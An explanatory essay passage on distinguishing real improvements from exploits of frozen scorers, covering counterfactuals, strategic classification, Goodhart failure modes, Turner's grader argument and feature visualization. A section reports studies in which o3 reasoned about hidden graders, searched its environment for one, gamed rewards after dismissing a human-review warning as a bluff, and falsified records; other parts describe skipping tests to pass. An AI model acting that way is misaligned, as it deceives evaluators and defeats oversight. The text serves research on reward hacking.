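Researchers who study automated decisions have had a similar argument about *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have changed a decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. To find such an explanation, a program looks for an input $x'$ that is close to the real one, $x$, but gets the desired decision:

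$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\, y_{\text{desired}}\big),$$

where $d$ and $d'$ measure distance and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An attacker can solve the same problem to find an adversarial example.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show that the match extends to particular algorithms. If the scorer is locally linear with weights $w$, a standard explanation method and two standard attacks can all return the same change at suitable settings, which is the shortest step to the target score $s$:

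$$\delta = \frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Requiring realistic inputs does not separate improvements from exploits either. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared an explanation method and an attack that both search the outputs of a generative model. They found that their objectives are the same when both use the same generator and can change every feature.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, disagreeing with an early paper by Wachter and colleagues that called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". His main argument is a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. The search would still find counterfactuals for it, such as a picture of a 9 that resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples, because the classifier would label the 9 correctly. For Freiesleben, the main difference is that the model must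 misclassify an adversarial example. Changing the user's aims or the choice of distance does not turn one into the other.

In Freiesleben's loan example, the applicant could get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, and the formula treats that change the same way as a higher salary. Freiesleben also observes that attacks on images achieve misclassification "more or less by accident". The attacker searches for a nearby input with a different label, and in a space with so many dimensions, most such inputs happen to be misclassified. Neither the attacker's objective nor the objective of a training run includes a term for whether the new label is wrong.

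### Gaming, improvement and causes

The loan applicant may also change her actual circumstances in response to the scoring rule. Economists and computer scientists study this under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as using methods that break no rules but give a person an unintended advantage. This description doesn't settle whether an applicant who pays off a debt because the bank rewards it is gaming the rule.

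Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the line by asking what happens to the quality that the classifier is supposed to predict. In their model, a person with features $x$ chooses the change $a$ that maximizes $f(x+a) - c(a;x)$, the classifier's output minus the cost of the change. (A policy under a KL penalty solves a problem of the same form.) Let $Y$ be the true label before people respond and $Y'$ the label they would have afterwards. The improvement that the classifier incentivizes is

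$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y'] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If this is positive, the classifier incentivizes improvement. Otherwise it incentivizes gaming.

Their running example is a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill either way, but rewarding contributions makes applicants more skilled only if contributing builds skill.

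Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design good incentives without solving this kind of problem. Suppose an analyst knows which variables are directly causally linked but not the direction of each link. Suppose the analyst also has a procedure that takes a data distribution and a cost function and returns a classifier that incentivizes improvement, or reports failure if none exists.

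To find the direction of the causal link between $A$ and $B$, the analyst makes $B$ the label and sets the costs so that people can change $A$ for free but would lose by changing anything else. If $A$ causes $B$, some change to $A$ raises $B$ on average, and the procedure returns a classifier that rewards that change. If $B$ causes $A$, changing $A$ does nothing to $B$, and the procedure reports failure. Running the procedure once per link is enough to find every direction. Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure must rely on causal knowledge from another source.

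The proof assumes that for every causal link, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This fails if $Y = \varepsilon X$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero, because changing $X$ alters the spread of $Y$ but never its average. Miller and colleagues also say that theirs is not a hardness result, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reports that later researchers have obtained this knowledge through indirect experiments over repeated rounds, or from the effects of previously published classifiers, in each case with assumptions about the causal structure.

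The theorem applies only partly to reward models. A job application only indicates the applicant's skill, but a reader judges a response by its text, so changing the text can directly change the response's quality. Developers don't know which properties of the text matter. Comparisons of ordinary summaries may show that longer ones tend to win, but not whether lengthening a particular summary would make people prefer it. Developers can find that out by editing the summary and asking people again, which is far easier than changing an applicant's work history. Stiennon and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they used edited summaries to detect their reward model's bias toward length.

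A classifier can encourage improvement even when it rewards a feature that does not cause quality, so relying only on causes of quality is an unreliable rule of thumb for making a classifier safer. Miller and colleagues show this with a chain in which $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, such as study, skill and a test result. The classifier rewards only the test result, which has no effect on skill. But if studying makes it easier to raise the result, people will study, and their skill will rise. In the model, the cost function for a change $a$ is $\tfrac12 a^{\mathsf T} C a$, where $C$ is a matrix with determinant 1, and the average gain in skill is $-C_{12}$. With $C_{12} = -0.5$, changing $X$ and $Z$ together takes less effort than changing them separately, and skill rises by 0.5.

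The outcome therefore depends on both the scorer and which changes are easiest to make. Under a KL penalty, the easiest changes are modest increases in behaviors the reference policy already shows fairly often.

### Features that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples depend on features that genuinely predict the label. Exploits may therefore depend on features with a real connection to quality, although the analysis so far might suggest otherwise.

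In their definitions, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *useful* if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. When the two classes are equally common, this is the correlation between the feature and the label, which is much like the condition that Laidlaw and colleagues impose on a proxy. A feature is *robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

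$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. If the feature $f$ is linear, the worst change to the input is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which lowers $y f(x)$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A feature with a correlation of 0.3 is non-robust if that reduction exceeds 0.3.

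To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for every training image. They altered each image slightly to push an existing network towards the new class, and relabeled the image with that class. Almost all the labels now looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

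| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabeled | 63.3% |
| Altered towards the next class in the list and relabeled | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

In the last of these experiments, every cat was labeled "deer", so a network that learned the visible features of cats would have labeled ordinary cats as deer. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the tiny alterations contained patterns also found in real photographs of the new class.

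Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* the same year. Goh pointed out that random relabeling can leave a weak link between visible features and the new labels, which could account for some of the 63.3%, though he found no such link in the next-class version. Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images that another network has mislabeled. He interpreted the original experiment as one network passing its knowledge to another through its errors.

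The most relevant reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. A new network trained on them learned little that carried over to ordinary images. Nakkiran also described a task with no useful non-robust features, on which standard training still produced vulnerable networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and are partly responsible. Evidently, an adversarial example can come from a real regularity in the data or from a quirk of one network.

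Freiesleben takes the 2019 results to mean that adversarial examples are a "human-centered phenomenon", since the networks use real information that people ignore. But the altered cat is still an exploit if the classifier is judged by what the picture shows. The pattern predicts "deer" in ordinary photographs because photographing deer produces it, and adding the pattern doesn't put a deer in the picture. Wang and colleagues describe something similar in language models, where training amplifies traits such as verbosity that correlate with high scores but don't cause success. To formalize this for text, someone would have to choose the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, since text has no obvious equivalent of an imperceptible change.

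### Three hard cases

Suppose a scorer rewards only length, and the true quality of an answer is $2L - L^2$, where $L$ is its length in hundreds of words. A policy that starts with 50-word answers has a quality of 0.75. Quality peaks at 1 at 100 words, then falls to 0.75 at 150 and 0 at 200.

The definitions give different results for the policy at 150 words. The 150-word and 100-word answers form a reversed pair. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, there is no hacking, because quality has not fallen below its starting value. Under the working definition, the whole run is an exploit, because the score has tripled and quality is unchanged. But if the policy had started at 20 words, where quality is 0.36, the same result would be an improvement. A claim that training has produced an exploit must therefore include the starting point.

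Averages can also hide exploits. Longer answers might help on most prompts and hurt on the rest, so the policy improves on average while many of its responses get worse. Bukharin and colleagues found that policies trained well past their best point often still wrote high-quality responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and that these responses were not necessarily worse than the initial policy's.

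A feature can predict quality without causing it. Suppose answers with citations are usually more accurate because careful writers tend to cite. A policy could raise its score by inventing citations, or by learning to consult sources and cite them. Definitions that compare quality before and after optimization can distinguish these cases. Knowing that citations don't cause accuracy is a good reason to expect an exploit, but it doesn't guarantee one, just as rewarding a test result can sometimes lead people to study.

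**Experts and lay raters.** Suppose training makes medical answers more confident and easier to read. Lay raters prefer the new answers, but doctors find more mistakes in them. If the developers built the reward model to predict what lay readers like, the change is an improvement, and the doctors are objecting to the choice of reference. If the developers wanted to estimate medical accuracy and used lay raters because they were cheaper, the change is an exploit, even though the reward model could have identical weights in both cases.

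Freiesleben's definition does not settle the case when even the experts disagree about an input's label, because the input then has no true label. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the measured success rate of one set of attacks ranged from 24% to 83% depending on the judge.

### Why the scorer cannot settle the question alone

The medical example suggests a general argument that no test based only on the frozen scorer can reliably separate improvements from exploits.

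1. Such a test can use the outputs from before and after optimization, along with anything computable from the scorer, including its scores, gradients and internal activations.
2. Whether the change is an improvement depends on true quality.
3. The same scorer and the same outputs are compatible with different assignments of true quality, some in which quality rose and some in which it didn't.
4. The test must give the same answer under all of these assignments, so it is wrong under some of them.

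Premise 2 is true by definition, and premise 1 only specifies what the test may use, so premise 3 is the one to dispute. The linear scorer supports premise 3, because raising $x_0$ alone is an improvement if quality is $x_0$ and an exploit if quality depends only on the other features.

Developers fit a reward model to human judgments, so some assignments of true quality are far more plausible than others, and a higher score is evidence of higher quality. But that evidence comes from the human judgments and from tests on ordinary outputs, which are information from outside the model.

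Laidlaw and colleagues show how far a little outside information can go. Measure the changes in score and in true reward in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $\chi^2$ be a measure of distance that heavily penalizes outputs that have become much more likely. Provided that the optimized policy produces nothing the base policy never would,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{score gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

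If $r = 0.6$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a score gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. But 1 is the largest score gain possible at that distance, and a score gain of 0.8 guarantees no true gain. Developers can apply this bound without judging any optimized outputs, but they still need to estimate $r$, which requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's outputs.

Another objection is that there might be signs that the scorer is unreliable on a given input, such as activations that are unusual for ordinary inputs or disagreement with a second reward model trained slightly differently. Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement predicts quality. Its correlation with the gold score was close to zero (−0.05) among the initial policy's responses, but −0.70 among responses from a policy trained to make the reward models disagree. Disagreement can therefore be a good warning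 sign in some conditions, but it took a gold reward to identify those conditions, and an unusual output may also be exceptionally good.

The strongest reason to doubt premise 3 may be that a scorer could contain information that its score doesn't reflect. A reward model built from a language model might have an internal signal that a citation is fake and still give the answer a high score. A test that read this signal could catch the exploit. But somebody would first need examples of real and fake citations to establish that the signal tracks the fake ones. And if developers subtracted the signal from the score, they would have a new frozen scorer, to which the same argument applies.

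Contradictory scores can reveal an error without a reference, but only with a small piece of outside knowledge. If a scorer gives very different scores to two paraphrases of the same answer, and the paraphrases are equally good, at least one score must be wrong. The assumption that they are equally good is outside knowledge, like the image attacker's assumption that the true label stays the same. The contradiction also doesn't reveal which score is wrong.

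The argument therefore rules out tests that use no outside information, but it doesn't imply that someone must judge every output. Freiesleben suggests that partial causal knowledge may often be enough to prove that a change in classification is unjustified. A bank that knows pets have no effect on repayment can reject a gain that comes entirely from two extra pets, without waiting to see whether the applicant repays.

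## Whether an attack needs an attacker

If the scorer can't show whether a gain is an exploit, we can look at the person or process doing the search. Gilmer and colleagues' definition depends on what the people involved intended, so under it the panda is an attack and the gymnastics summary is an accident.

This leaves out the policy, which can come to aim at fooling its scorer even when the developer training it has good intentions. Whether such an aim matters is an old question in the literature on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

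### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial one involves a second agent.

*Regressional* failure occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If a score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

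$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

With means of 0 and equal variances, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, because real quality accounts for half the variance of the score, as in the linear example. Expected quality is lower than the score, but it never falls as the score rises, so this mechanism can't produce overoptimization by itself. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this mechanism isn't Goodhart's law, since height can remain as good a guide among very tall players as it was before.

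*Extremal* failure occurs when the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The scorer may have learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change, as when wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the gauge starts reading low. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer longer answers from its training data, then applies that rule to answers far longer than any in the data. They expected this mechanism to explain most of the decline in quality in their experiments.

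*Causal* failure occurs when changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, if a classifier rewards length because informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative.

*Adversarial* failure comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the proxy, whom Manheim and Garrabrant call the regulator. In one version, the agent exploits a selection it knows the regulator will make. Suppose each option has a measurement error of $+1$ or $-1$ and a value to the agent of $+1$ or $-1$, both independent and random. The agent discards every option where the two differ. It hasn't gained anything yet, because half the remaining options are still bad for it. But the regulator then picks options with high measurements, which favors an error of $+1$, and every remaining option with that error is good for the agent.

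The other version is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India. British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. The breeders didn't need to wish anybody harm. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the incentive simply adds the regulator's metric $M_R$ to whatever goal $G_A$ the agent already had:

$$G_A' = G_A + M_R.$$

A developer who trains a policy on a reward model's score does something very similar, if a policy counts as an agent with a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant include a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent triggers regressional or extremal failure merely by applying selection pressure. Under that reading, an ordinary training run could be adversarial even if neither the developer nor the policy tried to deceive anyone.

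Gao and colleagues reserve the term more narrowly for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". In 2022 they thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their measurements might stop being a reliable guide once models could.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that the taxonomy defines most of its categories statistically but defines the adversarial one by the presence of an agent. The categories can therefore overlap. Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems right, and it weakens the case for using intent as the dividing line. An agent's aims can explain why a search arrived at a bad output, but the scorer's error on that output is still one of the ordinary kinds.

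### An adversary without a mind

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, does not require an adversary to have intent. Many proposals for making AI safe use a "helper" model, such as a reward model, to train or check a "main" model. The essay argues that helpers are vulnerable by default, and that the adversary "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights).

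The main system's incentive and ability to exploit the helper matter instead. Incentive here requires no desire. It is high when developers train the main system to raise the helper's output, because exploiting the helper then satisfies the training objective. Ability depends on computing power and on information about the helper, which can range from a rough idea of its tests to full access to its weights. The essay rates several proposals on this basis, though it calls the ratings subjective.

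| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where models help people judge other models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation, where copies of an imitating model answer parts of a question | High | Low | Medium |
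| Auditing tools that only inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Gradient descent also trains the imitating model, where the risk is much lower, so the danger comes from the objective rather than the procedure. Imitation training doesn't reward outputs that a scorer overrates, and its nearest equivalent of reward hacking is overfitting to the demonstrations.

The row for auditing tools is less obvious because these tools provide no training signal. But developers may abort a run or change its settings when a tool raises an alarm, and over many runs they tend to keep whatever passes. Researchers who repeatedly consult the same test set unintentionally overfit to it in the same way.

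FAR.AI's analysis fits the mathematics of the two searches better than a test of intent does, since the black-box attacker and the Gaussian policy use the same update regardless of intent. But it only estimates the risk of exploitation before a run, and a policy with a strong incentive to exploit its scorer may still improve, as Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer did under moderate pressure.

### Turner's argument against optimizing for a grader

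Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the aim itself is the mistake. In his standard example, developers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a *grader* that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an agent whose goal is to find plans the grader rates highly. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent cares only about the grader's output and searches a vast range of plans for the highest rating.
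2. Any grader that people can build will badly overrate some of those plans.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will find such plans, and some will outscore every plan that really makes many diamonds.
4. The agent will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader.
5. Developers can give an agent other kinds of motivation, so they should avoid this design.

This is partly supported by the *optimizer's curse*, which is the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-rated plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, the gap is still only about 4.9 points. Turner's conclusion depends on rare, enormous errors, which ordinary noise like this doesn't produce. He suggests that even a panel of people who could deliberate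 for 5,000 years would make such errors, because some plans would manipulate the panel.

FAR.AI's forecasts give the second premise some support. The 2023 essay put a 20% probability on adversarial robustness being solved before AI transforms society, 45% on it being solved afterwards, and 35% on it never being solved. Its standard was modest, since robustness would count as solved even if attackers could still cause limited errors, as long as they couldn't cause catastrophes.

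Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the third premise, arguing that a grader doesn't have to be right about every possible plan, only robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. This is a gap in the argument, and it matters for trained policies because they don't search all outputs equally. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, an output that the reference policy produces a million times less often than another must outscore it by about $14\beta$ to become equally common. Exploits that are rare under the reference policy and only modestly overrated therefore stay rare, though an enormous error could still overcome the penalty.

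Most of the dispute concerned the fifth premise. Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. It still estimates which plans will produce them, but a plan that exploits errors in those estimates would get it fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid such plans and to check its own reasoning. For an agent that wants high evaluations, fooling the grader counts as success. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* says that an agent that cares only about some objective's output doesn't care about diamonds.

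Shah replied that training might instill the wrong value. If developers mistakenly reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures, and will then search just as hard for plans that produce pictures instead of diamonds. Nothing would have gone wrong by the agent's own values, but a strong search would again be exploiting a gap between what people wanted and what they specified. Turner answered that imperfect values need not be disastrous, whereas a single overrated plan is enough to ruin a search for the highest rating. Shah accepted that the two designs differ but thought it unclear which would be safer.

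Other critics pointed out that people already deal with adversarial proposals. For example, a charitable funder expects some applicants to write whatever will win the grant, so it tightens its checks. Turner agreed that this makes sense where such applicants already exist, but saw no reason for developers to build an equivalent into their own system.

Shah's objection seems strong against the claim that valuing things directly removes the problem. It is weaker against the distinction between an agent that corrects an error it discovers in its evaluations and one that uses the error.

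Turner explicitly limits the argument to how a trained agent makes decisions, so it doesn't apply to every use of a grader in training. Updates that reward high-scoring outputs may leave a policy with only a habit, such as writing long answers, and no representation of the scorer. The training procedure then raises the score, but the policy has no aim concerning it. This probably describes the summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020.

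### Models that reason about their graders

It is no longer a safe description of all policies. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen, of the safety lab Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied o3, a model that reasons in text before answering. They examined a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to increase its abilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In ability tests, this share stayed at zero, but a broader category, reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, increased in both kinds of test. The model considered what hidden checks might detect, how someone might have implemented the scoring, and which answer would earn the most reward. At times it searched its environment for a grader.

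Longer reasoning didn't explain why the model thought about graders more often. In one scenario that tempted it to falsify records, such thinking became more common while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same. But the researchers also saw very little successful reward hacking in training over the same period, so a model can think about a grader without exploiting it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether beliefs about a grader actually change what a model does. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

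$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader favors it} - \text{rate when the grader opposes it}.$$

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap. The gap tended to grow across successive versions of o3 from the same kind of training. It stayed small when the invented documents put two other authorities in conflict. The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on what it believed graders rewarded.

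To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap was 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the behavior less thoroughly.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 polemic, argues that any capable language model will reason about where its input came from, and that the supposed line between a scenario and the world outside it is unclear. This is a fair objection to counting remarks about tests, but it has less force against the experiment with two copies, where the model has to choose between a grader and someone else.

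Warnings don't reliably stop the behavior either. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a version of the model from late in training sometimes still gamed its reward after being told that a human might review the response. It often concluded in its reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

Gao and colleagues' remark about weak models is therefore out of date. Current models can represent a grader, form beliefs about what it rewards and act on those beliefs against a user's request. But these experiments mostly concern graders the models imagined or read about. They don't measure how quickly such a model would exploit a particular frozen reward model, or whether the 2022 measurements would break down as predicted.

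### What intent can settle

Intent affects responsibility. Someone who publishes an altered image to get past a filter is responsible for the result in a way that a developer whose training run goes unexpectedly badly is not. However, a developer who sees the warning signs and continues may be negligent.

A policy's aims also affect how its failures generalize. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can exploit rewards through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards at all. Penalizing the habit may remove it. A reward-seeking model may respond to the same penalty by updating its estimate of what graders catch, and it may behave differently again when it predicts no grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran into this difficulty with the record-keeping scenario, where further training cut the falsification rate from 95.2%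 to 0.7% and the share of cases with reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. They couldn't yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down the old ones.

The third effect is on how hard the search is. Training can reinforce only outputs that the policy produces. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each blind sample, a million samples have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A policy that can work out how the same scorer operates might write the exploit on its first attempt.

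None of this affects whether an output is an exploit. Suppose two models submit identical programs that skip the same difficult test, one out of habit and the other after reasoning about the grader. If the scorer rewards the programs even though they are no better than before, both are exploits. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar position on cheating in AI evaluations, saying that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended. The evaluator's intent matters because it determines what the score was supposed to measure.

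## When maximizing a network's score gives noise and when it gives meaning

To learn what a neural network has learned to detect, researchers often run the same search an attacker would, but without trying to fool the network. In this method, called *feature visualization*, they pick a part of a trained network, such as its output for "starfish" or a single unit in an inner layer, and look for the image that raises its value the most. The network is a frozen scorer, the unit's value is the proxy score, and the researchers hope the image will show what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. Sometimes they get static and sometimes a recognizable animal, often with much the same update rule, so something other than the rule must explain the difference.

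### Static with 99.99% confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, mostly searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't use gradients. It stored the best image so far for each class, picked one of these at random, mutated it, and kept the result for any class in which it scored higher. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like static to a person but that the network assigned to a digit with 99.99% confidence.

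The same search did worse against AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes had reached 99%. The researchers then had the search mutate a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, instead of mutating pixels one by one. This tends to give symmetric and repeating patterns. Median confidence reached 88.11% after only 5,000 rounds.

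Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this second representation to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognize, so the search space contained recognizable images. Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped to find them, but they mostly got fragments of objects. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. These features separate baseballs and remote controls from the other 998 classes, so an image could score highly without the rest of the object.

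Their leading explanation is that a classifier only compares classes with each other. If all classes are equally common, a perfect classifier computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')}.$$

Suppose an image is a billion times less likely than a typical photograph of a baseball under the baseball class, and a million times less likely than that under all the other classes combined. The classifier should then assign a 99.9999% probability to "baseball", which correctly reflects the ratio between the classes. But the score doesn't show how improbable the image is under every class, which a model of $p(x)$ would.

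Nguyen and colleagues also tried putting the fooling images into a class of their own and retraining. For digits, 15 rounds of this didn't help. For ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures into the new class, because it had learned the visual style of the method that made both sets of images.

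### What each remedy removes

Gradient ascent on pixels has the same problem. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise and follows the gradient of a unit's value. Without further constraints, this produces mostly high-frequency patterns, which Olah et al. think are closely related to adversarial examples. Layers that skip or pool positions may be part of the cause, because they leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah et al. sort the remedies by how strongly each restricts the image.

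The weakest group discourages high frequencies, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. This reduces static but also softens sharp edges, which real photographs contain, so some researchers use a filter that blurs everything except edges.

Another group of remedies requires the score to stay high when the image changes slightly. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to 5%. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up with particular pixels then adds little to the average score. The restriction applies to position and scale rather than to what pictures look like, so the result depends less on assumptions about photographs than it would under the other remedies.

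Changing the coordinates of the search is a different kind of intervention. Write the image as $x = Az$, with $A$ chosen so that the coordinates of $z$ are uncorrelated and equally variable across ordinary photographs. Then $AA^{\mathsf T} = \Sigma$, the covariance of photographs. A gradient step in $z$ is $\eta A^{\mathsf T}\nabla r(x)$, which moves the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta\, AA^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla r(x) = \eta\,\Sigma\,\nabla r(x).$$

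Broad patches of light and color vary a lot between photographs, so the search moves quickly in those directions and slowly towards static. The Gaussian policy in the linear example favored high-variance features in the same way. Every image is still reachable and the highest-scoring images are the same as before, but a search of a few thousand steps ends at a different image. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different peaks. They did observe that measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel, as the panda attack does, increases high frequencies, so the attacker's usual measure of a small step favors noise from the start.

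The strongest remedy short of using real photographs is a *learned prior*, a second model trained on photographs. One version searches only among the outputs of an image generator. Another adds the prior's log-probability to the classifier's:

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the maximum is now the most probable image of class $y$ rather than the baseball that is a billion times too unlikely. A KL penalty has a similar effect on a policy, with the reference model in place of $p(x)$.

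Learned priors give the most photorealistic visualizations, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Comparing units helps separate the two. Because the same prior applies to every unit, a consistent difference between two units' visualizations must come from the network, while features they share, such as believable fur, could come entirely from the prior. Even then, the prior can add details that the unit doesn't respond to. If a unit responds to round outlines, a generator trained on photographs may fill in a complete football, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects footballs.

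Strong priors also hide information, because a search confined to realistic images can't separate a feature from whatever usually accompanies it. Olah and colleagues value weakly constrained search because it can show what actually drives a unit, including responses that no photograph would reveal. Noise from such a search is therefore useful evidence for someone auditing a scorer.

### Doubts about the recognizable pictures

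Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are deliberately misleading. In one, they wired a unit that responds to feathers to a unit that responds to donuts, with a small classifier that passes the feather signal when the input is a photograph and the donut signal when the input comes from a visualization search. The unit therefore works normally on photographs, but anyone who visualizes it sees a donut. After they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

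The switch has to detect images produced during an optimization search, and it does so with 99.49% accuracy on held-out images. So in this setting, a detector can identify an optimizer's output from the image alone. This doesn't establish whether the image is misleading, because the switch would flag an accurate visualization of a donut unit just as readily as a misleading one.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few people would build such a network, so they also tested an ordinary one, the ImageNet classifier Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activity caused by visualizations of the output classes with the activity caused by photographs of the same classes. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 in the first two thirds of the layers.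 There, the activity from a cat visualization was about as similar to the activity from a pizza photograph as to the activity from a cat photograph. Similarity rose only in the last third, close to the output that the search had maximized.

They also prove that the approach has no general guarantee. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. For any rule that uses this information to predict the unit's response to other images, there is a network that fits the information but for which the rule does no better, in the worst case, than always guessing the midpoint. This holds even for networks trained in the usual way, though most of them may behave better. The result applies equally to reward models, so an auditor can learn little from the top-scoring response about how the model scores everyday responses.

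### Changing the scorer instead

All of these remedies constrain the search without changing the network. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed the network instead. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, they ran plain projected gradient ascent, with no blurring, jitter or learned prior, on an adversarially trained classifier. This produced recognizable animals and objects. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras.

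Adversarial training in effect minimizes the average loss $L$ after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

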